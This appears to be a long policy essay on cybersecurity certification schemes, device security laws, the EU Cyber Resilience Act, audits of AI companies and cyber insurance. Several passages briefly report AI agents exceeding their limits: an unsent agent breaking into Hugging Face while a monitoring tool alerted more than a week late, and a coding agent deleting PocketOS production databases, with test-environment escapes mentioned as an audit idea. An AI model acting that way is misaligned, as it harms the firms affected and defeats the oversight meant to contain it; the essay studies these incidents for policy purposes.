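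The NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency behind the Cyber Essentials certification scheme, reported that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely than others to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. The UK's cybersecurity minister cited it as proof that the scheme works. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites an earlier figure of 80 percent fewer claims among organizations with the same policy.

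Careful firms may be more likely to get certified, which would explain part of the difference. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim in a year, and 8 in every 1,000 certified firms do. If 40 of those 1,000 certified firms would have claimed without the scheme, it prevented 32 claims, a reduction of 80 percent. If only 16 would have claimed, the reduction is 50 percent. For the scheme to have no effect, certified firms would have to be less than a twelfth as likely to claim even without it, which is hard to believe.

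The insurance may also distort the comparison. Certified firms get their policy free and may forget they have it, while other firms chose to buy theirs, perhaps because they expected trouble. The insurer could test for selection by comparing firms that got certified voluntarily with those that did so mainly because government contracts required it. Pye Tait Consulting found that 35 percent of firms first got certified for that reason. If those firms claim as rarely as the volunteers, certification probably explains most of the difference in claims.

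Pye Tait Consulting's own evidence is weaker than the claims data. The firm surveyed 606 organizations that had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them, but most also said they would probably have adopted them anyway. The uncertified organizations were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the controls protected against 99 percent of vulnerabilities that attackers could use over the internet. That study tested known vulnerabilities, which are easier to defend against than an attacker who tries something else after failing.

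The minister also claimed that organizations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through suppliers. In the survey, 8 percent of users that relied on the scheme this way had noticed fewer such incidents, and 57 percent found it too difficult to judge.

How much selection matters depends on what the certificate is for. A company choosing a supplier benefits if certified suppliers are safer, whether or not the certificate made them so. A government that wants fewer break-ins needs the certificate to change what firms do. By February 2024, just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Most of Britain's businesses have no employees, but even among employers the share was probably only about 2 percent.

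Cyber Essentials applicants also pay for their own certification, and more than 340 certification bodies compete for them, an arrangement that caused trouble elsewhere. The government sets the controls and one organization oversees all the bodies, which gives some protection. The controls are also simple enough to check, unlike the claims of products in MITRE's tests. However, firms get 14 days to install critical updates, which may be too slow against attackers using AI.

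### Device labels in Singapore

Singapore introduced security labels for internet-connected home devices in 2020. The label has four levels:

1. The device has no shared default password and receives software updates.
2. Its maker also followed secure design practices.
3. An approved laboratory has also analyzed its software.
4. A laboratory has also tried to break into it.

Makers mostly vouch for their own products at the first two levels, so buyers need to know that the upper levels mean much more. Unlike a simple pass, a graded label gives a maker that already meets the minimum a reason to do better.

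A few hundred products have Singapore's label, and Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognize it, which spares makers some repeated testing. This suggests that makers find the label useful, but nobody seems to have compared break-ins on labeled and unlabeled devices, and the makers that volunteered may have built better devices anyway. Since April 2021, Singapore has required Wi-Fi routers sold there to have at least the first level of the label.

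### Britain's ban on default passwords

A label only helps if buyers care about what it measures, but the harm from an insecure device often falls on strangers. In 2016 the Mirai malware tried about 60 common factory passwords and took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers. Its operators used them to flood other systems with traffic, making several major websites unreachable. Most owners of the devices probably noticed nothing and would have paid little for a better password.

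A legal minimum removes the choice. Since April 29, 2024, companies selling internet-connected consumer products in Britain have had to do three things:

- give each device its own password or have the user set one
- publish a way to report security flaws
- state how long the device will receive security updates.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

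The password rule works even on careless makers that would never have applied for a label, and a regulator can check compliance by buying the device. The rule also lasts fairly well as a defense, because an AI agent can't log in with a factory password that doesn't exist. The update rule is weaker because it sets no minimum support period. A maker can comply by announcing a short support period for a camera, and buyers then have to notice. Neither rule fixes devices that were already in people's homes. There seem to be no published measurements of the law's effect on break-ins.

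### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including free products that companies supply commercially. Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, sets out the timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must start reporting flaws that attackers are using and severe security incidents |
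| December 11, 2026 | The Commission's target for having enough independent inspection bodies |
| December 11, 2027 | All the other requirements apply |

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They will also have to fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Companies that break the rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with more than €600 million in turnover. A smaller company that saves €300,000 by breaking the rules would lose money on average if its chance of the maximum fine were above 2 percent, though regulators rarely start at the maximum.

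Making the rules compulsory removes adverse selection, since good and bad firms alike have to meet them, but it doesn't solve the problem of who pays the evaluator. Most manufacturers will assess their own products. Makers of higher-risk products, such as firewalls, will need an independent body to assess them, and as with Common Criteria, the manufacturer will usually choose and pay that body. Under the compulsory rules, though, national authorities can check products afterwards, take them off the market and fine the maker, so a lenient evaluation is worth less to the manufacturer.

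The requirement to sell products without "known" exploitable vulnerabilities could also discourage manufacturers from looking for them. The act requires regular security tests to counter this incentive.

#### Open-source software

Like the product liability directive, the act exempts volunteers and makes a company responsible for any of their code that it builds into its product. Foundations and similar organizations that support open-source software for commercial use, which the act calls stewards, have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no fines.

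From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in such a component must also tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written, according to *Get Ready*, a guide by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. This partly addresses the free riding on projects such as curl, because companies can no longer keep their fixes to themselves. But the duty to share applies only once a fix exists, so companies that scan their products with AI could send maintainers thousands more reports to check without any fixes attached.

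#### The first months of reporting

A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and more details within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for an incident. These duties also cover products already on the market. They should help with the undersupply of threat intelligence, since companies that used to wait for others to share now have to contribute.

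Werry and colleagues point out, though, that the duty does not strictly require manufacturers to fix the flaws they report. The final deadline for a flaw starts to run only when a fix is available, so a manufacturer that never produces a fix never reaches the deadline. That should change in December 2027, when the duty to repair begins. The reporting duty also covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so it would not have applied to the September flaw in curl, which nobody is known to have exploited.

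ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the website that takes the reports. *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* lists several user guides dated September 9 and 10, so manufacturers had a day or two to read those versions before the duty began. On November 4, less than eight weeks after the start, ENISA upgraded the platform and then had to update its instructions again. Stewards of open-source software can't yet judge the system from experience, because their reporting duty has not started.

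It is unclear whether the reports prevent break-ins. Authorities usually keep them confidential because a public list of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so outsiders can't see how many manufacturers have reported flaws or how quickly they fixed them. A secret collection of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for attackers. In three exceptional situations, a manufacturer can ask the national authority to limit who receives the details.

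### Certificates for AI agents

Companies can already buy certificates for their use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and responsibilities. An organization can meet it and still run an agent that an attacker can hijack. AIUC-1, a certificate from an American startup, focuses on the agents themselves and combines a review of a company's controls with attempts to make its agent misbehave. Sacra expects AI governance to become the next big market for Vanta, which mainly helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits.

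Criminals won't apply for either certificate, so neither can stop an agent built to attack. The certificates could reduce the number of business agents that attackers can take over, and perhaps the number that break into other systems by accident. But a company with a risky agent and nervous customers has the most to gain from a certificate, as TRUSTe's worst members did. The applicant also pays for the audit. However, AIUC arranges insurance for agents, so a lenient certificate could later cost AIUC and its insurance partners money. This gives AIUC a better reason to be strict than TRUSTe had.

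Researchers could repeat Edelman's test on agents by running the same attacks against certified and uncertified ones. Until someone does, buyers can't know whether certified agents are safer. A certificate may also become outdated quickly, because moving an agent to a new model replaces much of what the auditor examined.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September, known as the White House Accord, now have deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check.

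Adverse selection is a small problem here. The six companies include the developers of the strongest American models, and they joined under political pressure, so there is no reason to think the worst developers signed up first. The bigger problem is that some developers stayed out, including DeepSeek, whose model the operator of the July campaign used.

The accord is much more exposed to the second failure, because the companies hire their own auditors. An auditor with only one or two such clients would lose half or all of this work if one of them found it too strict. MITRE's experience also suggests that companies may leave when a test becomes demanding, and a voluntary agreement can't stop them.

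As in the Gujarat experiment, the six companies could pay into a common fund, and the White House or another body could assign auditors at random and have a second team recheck some of their work. Few people have the skills to audit these companies, and many who do have worked for one, so the assignment would need to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest. A simpler rule would require a company to announce when it replaces an auditor and let the departing auditor explain why.

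The value of these standards also depends heavily on whether they cover results or only paperwork. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert more than a week after the attack began. An auditor might have found this weakness by staging an escape from a test environment and timing the response, but not by confirming that OpenAI had a monitoring policy.

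## What insurers demand of the firms they cover

An auditor who wrongly approves a company's security may lose some reputation, but an insurer who does so has to pay for the break-in. Insurers therefore have a reason to find out which defenses work, charge less to firms that have them, and turn away the rest. In effect, they could regulate security without any new law. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) puts the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion last year, about 7 percent of what buyers spent on security itself.

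### An application, a premium and a claim

A firm usually applies through a broker and answers questions about two-factor login, backups and patching. Many insurers also scan its internet-facing systems. An underwriter then decides whether to accept the firm and sets the premium and the most the policy will pay.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms. A break-in costs a firm $1 million, and the policy pays $600,000 of it. Half of the firms use two-factor login, and 50 of them make a claim in a year, compared with 100 of the others. The insurer can learn from these claims that two-factor login halves the risk, which no single firm could learn from its own experience. Claims average $6,000 a year for a firm with two-factor login and $12,000 for one without it, so the insurer can offer a $6,000 discount.

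If the login costs $8,000 a year, a firm whose premium stays the same won't buy it, because it would save only $4,000 in uninsured losses. People take less care when somebody else pays, which economists call moral hazard. With the discount, the firm gains $10,000 and buys the login.

However, a firm with no insurance would gain the same $10,000, so the discount only restores the incentive that the insurance removed. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, ask why insurers would offer a stronger incentive than firms already have. One answer is that the insurer knows more than the firm. Another is that if an intruder gets from one client into a second, the insurer pays for both, so it has a reason to count a harm that the first client ignores. None of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed mentioned this.

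After a break-in, the insurer typically pays for lawyers and investigators, and may check the client's application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics maker hit by ransomware. The company had said it used two-factor login for administrators, but Travelers found that it protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. According to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an insurer can also treat a firm's answers about how it governs its AI as promises and use them to deny a claim.

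### Why insurers demanded little at first

In 2019, Woods and Moore compared these hopes with practice, using other researchers' studies of policies and nine interviews with underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market. Security was not a factor in 45 percent of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators. One underwriter said of discounts, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs." Application forms had few questions about technical defenses, and brokers often persuaded underwriters to judge large clients on a meeting or phone call instead.

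Competition explains much of why insurers demand little of the firms they cover. Brokers earn a percentage of the premium and steer clients toward insurers that ask the fewest questions, so a strict insurer loses business. Discounts are also small because the expected loss is small. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a median loss of $170,000 from a data breach and a yearly chance of 1.5 percent for information firms. The expected loss is therefore about $2,550 a year, and a defense that halved the risk would justify a discount of about $1,275. The average loss is higher because a few breaches are very expensive, but a discount of roughly that size won't pay for a security specialist.

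Insurers did better at helping firms after break-ins than at preventing them. Woods and Moore call this help the success story of cyber insurance, and all the underwriters they interviewed thought it reduced losses. Those savings are easier to see than the savings from preventing an attack.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Its researchers also doubted that insurers could collect reliable data on cyber risk, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber insurance failing to live up to expectations*. They recommended minimum security standards for underwriting, more data sharing, and compulsory cyber insurance for government suppliers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Insurance and the Challenge of Cybersecurity*.

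### What ransomware changed

Ransomware made this leniency expensive for insurers. The rating agency Fitch calculated that claims on standalone American cyber policies, including legal costs, rose to 73 percent of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42 percent over the previous five years. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130 percent higher in late 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers also began to refuse coverage to firms that lacked two-factor login for remote access and administrators.

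Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware ended a market that had rewarded the lowest standards and prices. RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) reports growing evidence that insurance was raising minimum standards, particularly among smaller firms. The research relied on interviews and workshops, so the size of the effect is unknown. Firms also had other reasons to buy two-factor login in those years, including the attacks themselves.

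Prices then fell again. The broker Howden estimated in 2025 that they were about 22 percent below their 2022 peak, and Claims Journal (2025) quoted the explanation that "there's a lot of capacity that is chasing risk." Firms that have installed two-factor login will probably keep it in the softer market because they have little reason to remove it. But insurers competing for clients may be slow to demand the next defense, just as AI makes attacks cheaper.

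RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* describes how kidnap insurers agreed on common norms for protecting clients and negotiating ransoms, and avoid competing on terms that could destabilize the market. Cyber insurers have struggled to agree on minimum standards. Agreement is easier in kidnap insurance because the market is small and specialized.

Insurers also can't influence firms they don't cover. In the British government's 2024 survey, 43 percent of businesses said they had some insurance against cyber risks, but only about 8 percent had a separate cyber policy. The smallest firms would gain most from an insurer's advice because they often lack security staff, but their premiums are too small to cover a detailed inspection.

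### Which defenses go with fewer claims

The most detailed evidence comes from companies that sell insurance, and outsiders can't check most of it.

| Source | Who produced it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, 2023 | Insurance broker | Firms without automated hardening of system settings were nearly six times as likely to have an incident; for full two-factor login the ratio was 1.4 |
| Coalition, 2024 | Insurer | Firms with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim |
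| Microsoft researchers, 2023 | Software company | Two-factor login cut the risk that an account would be taken over by 99 percent |
| Liu and colleagues, 2015 | Mostly university researchers | Measurements from outside a network predicted about 90 percent of incidents, with 10 percent false alarms |

The Microsoft and Marsh figures for two-factor login can both be right because Microsoft's describes accounts and Marsh's describes firms. Marsh's ratio of 1.4 means about 29 percent fewer incidents. Intruders also get in through unpatched servers, so if only 29 percent of break-ins depended on a stolen password, even a perfect login defense would prevent no more than that. Some firms may also have claimed protection they didn't fully have, as International Control Services did.

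Firms that harden their settings are probably more careful in other ways too, so Marsh's and Coalition's comparisons have the same weakness as the figure of 92 percent fewer claims for Cyber Essentials. Liu and colleagues weren't selling insurance, but they predicted incidents without testing whether changing a firm's settings would prevent them.

Independent researchers mostly lack data on victims' defenses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used a large commercial database of incidents and found that the effects of company size, industry and contagion vary with the type of incident. These findings help insurers set prices but don't show which defenses a firm should buy.

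Insurers could test whether two-factor login reduces claims by running an experiment. An insurer with 10,000 clients could offer it free to a random half and compare the two groups' claims. If two-factor login cut claims from 100 to 50, one year would probably be enough to show it.

### Losses that strike many clients at once

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It wants enough money to cover claims in all but the worst year in 200, which is roughly the European standard. Investors supply the capital it needs beyond average claims and expect a 10 percent return.

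Now suppose 100 clients use the same product, and about once a century attackers break into all 100 at once. Other risks are slightly lower, so the insurer still expects ten claims a year on average.

| | Independent losses | With the shared product |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in the 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $109 million |
| Capital beyond average claims | $9 million | $99 million |
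| Premium per firm, before expenses | $10,900 | $19,900 |

The premium nearly doubles although the average loss stays the same. Some firms will refuse to pay it, and an insurer may prefer to exclude events that hit many policyholders at once. After NotPetya, insurers argued that a war exclusion freed them from paying the drug company Merck, but New Jersey courts rejected the argument. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

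AI agents could make shared losses more common by letting gangs handle many more victims at once. Clients also increasingly depend on the same AI suppliers, a concern that the risk-modeling company CyberCube raised in April, according to Insurance Times (2026). Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, call this the one AI risk that poses a new problem for insurers, and found no public product that covers the combined losses across many insurers' clients.

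### What insurers did about AI agents in 2026

Ordinary cyber policies generally still cover criminal attacks that use AI. Beazley, a large cyber insurer, confirmed this in its wording in September, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). QBE takes a similar position and calls AI a "risk amplifier." Claims Journal reports that most insurers are clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions.

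Coverage is less certain for a break-in by an agent that nobody sent, like the one at Hugging Face. The agent enters without permission, so a policy that covers unauthorized access would probably pay. But some policies define an attacker in ways that may not fit software acting on its own, and insurers are still reviewing those definitions. An insurer that pays can usually take over its client's right to sue. Hugging Face didn't want a court fight with OpenAI, but an insurer with many exposed clients would have more to gain from a ruling on who is liable.

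The hardest case is a firm's own agent causing harm with access the firm gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted production databases at the software company PocketOS in April. Some insurers may decide that such a loss is not a cyber event because it involved no intruder or stolen password.

The strictest AI exclusions are outside cyber insurance. Since January, insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding coverage for it, though she founded a company that sells underwriters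 evidence for pricing AI risk.

QBE and Beazley have set lower limits in their cyber policies for some AI losses, such as unauthorized use of a client's AI service. Assured (2026), which advises insurance clients, defends the change, arguing that most policies had never clearly covered that loss. It also knew of no cyber claim refused because AI was involved.

New policies cover AI failures directly. Armilla offers up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million, and AIUC ties its cover to its audit of the client's agents. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. Where an insurer had taken a public position, 53 percent of the combinations promised cover, 20 percent excluded it, and the rest were unclear. These figures are based on what insurers advertise, so the share they would pay is probably lower. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports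 that two RAND researchers found most insurers silent about AI losses.

Insurers have few past claims to base prices on. Resilience, a cyber risk company, recorded no losses from AI-specific attack methods in its mid-2026 claims data (Mixides (2026), in *Resilience analysis shows AI is strengthening existing cyber attack method*). That doesn't rule out agents carrying out ordinary ransomware attacks. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the true total because losses go unidentified under other policies (Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

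### Public backstops

A public backstop is a government promise to cover the part of a disaster's losses that insurers can't. After the September 11 attacks, reinsurers, which insure insurers, withdrew from terrorism risk, and in 2002 Congress committed the government to sharing very large losses. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that officials assess whether cyberattacks needed a similar program, and in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy the White House promised to explore one.

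Woods and Moore wanted governments to wait for evidence of a shortage of cyber insurance before stepping in. They noted that reinsurers had stopped covering terrorism, whereas the problem in cyber insurance was weak demand. Insurers' later exclusions for state-backed attacks are some evidence of such a shortage. Critics also ask why taxpayers should protect companies that didn't install the patch that would have stopped NotPetya's main method of spreading.

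A backstop could also weaken insurers' reasons to reduce risk. In the example above, suppose the government paid all claims above $50 million a year for free. The premium would fall from $19,900 to about $13,500, and more firms would buy cover. Without the backstop, the insurer would save about $5 million a year in capital costs if it persuaded 50 of the 100 clients to switch to different products. With the backstop, it would save nothing, because its worst year would cost $50 million whether or not they switched.

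Making insurers share the losses would restore part of their incentive to diversify their clients. Under the American terrorism program, insurers pay 20 percent of losses above a deductible. With the same share here, the insurer would save about $1 million by diversifying.

In 2024, the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against risks too large for private insurers. Developers would have to join and pay fees based on how risky they were. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would design payments to reward honest answers. A government backstop for cyber insurance could similarly charge higher fees to insurers whose clients depend on the same few products.
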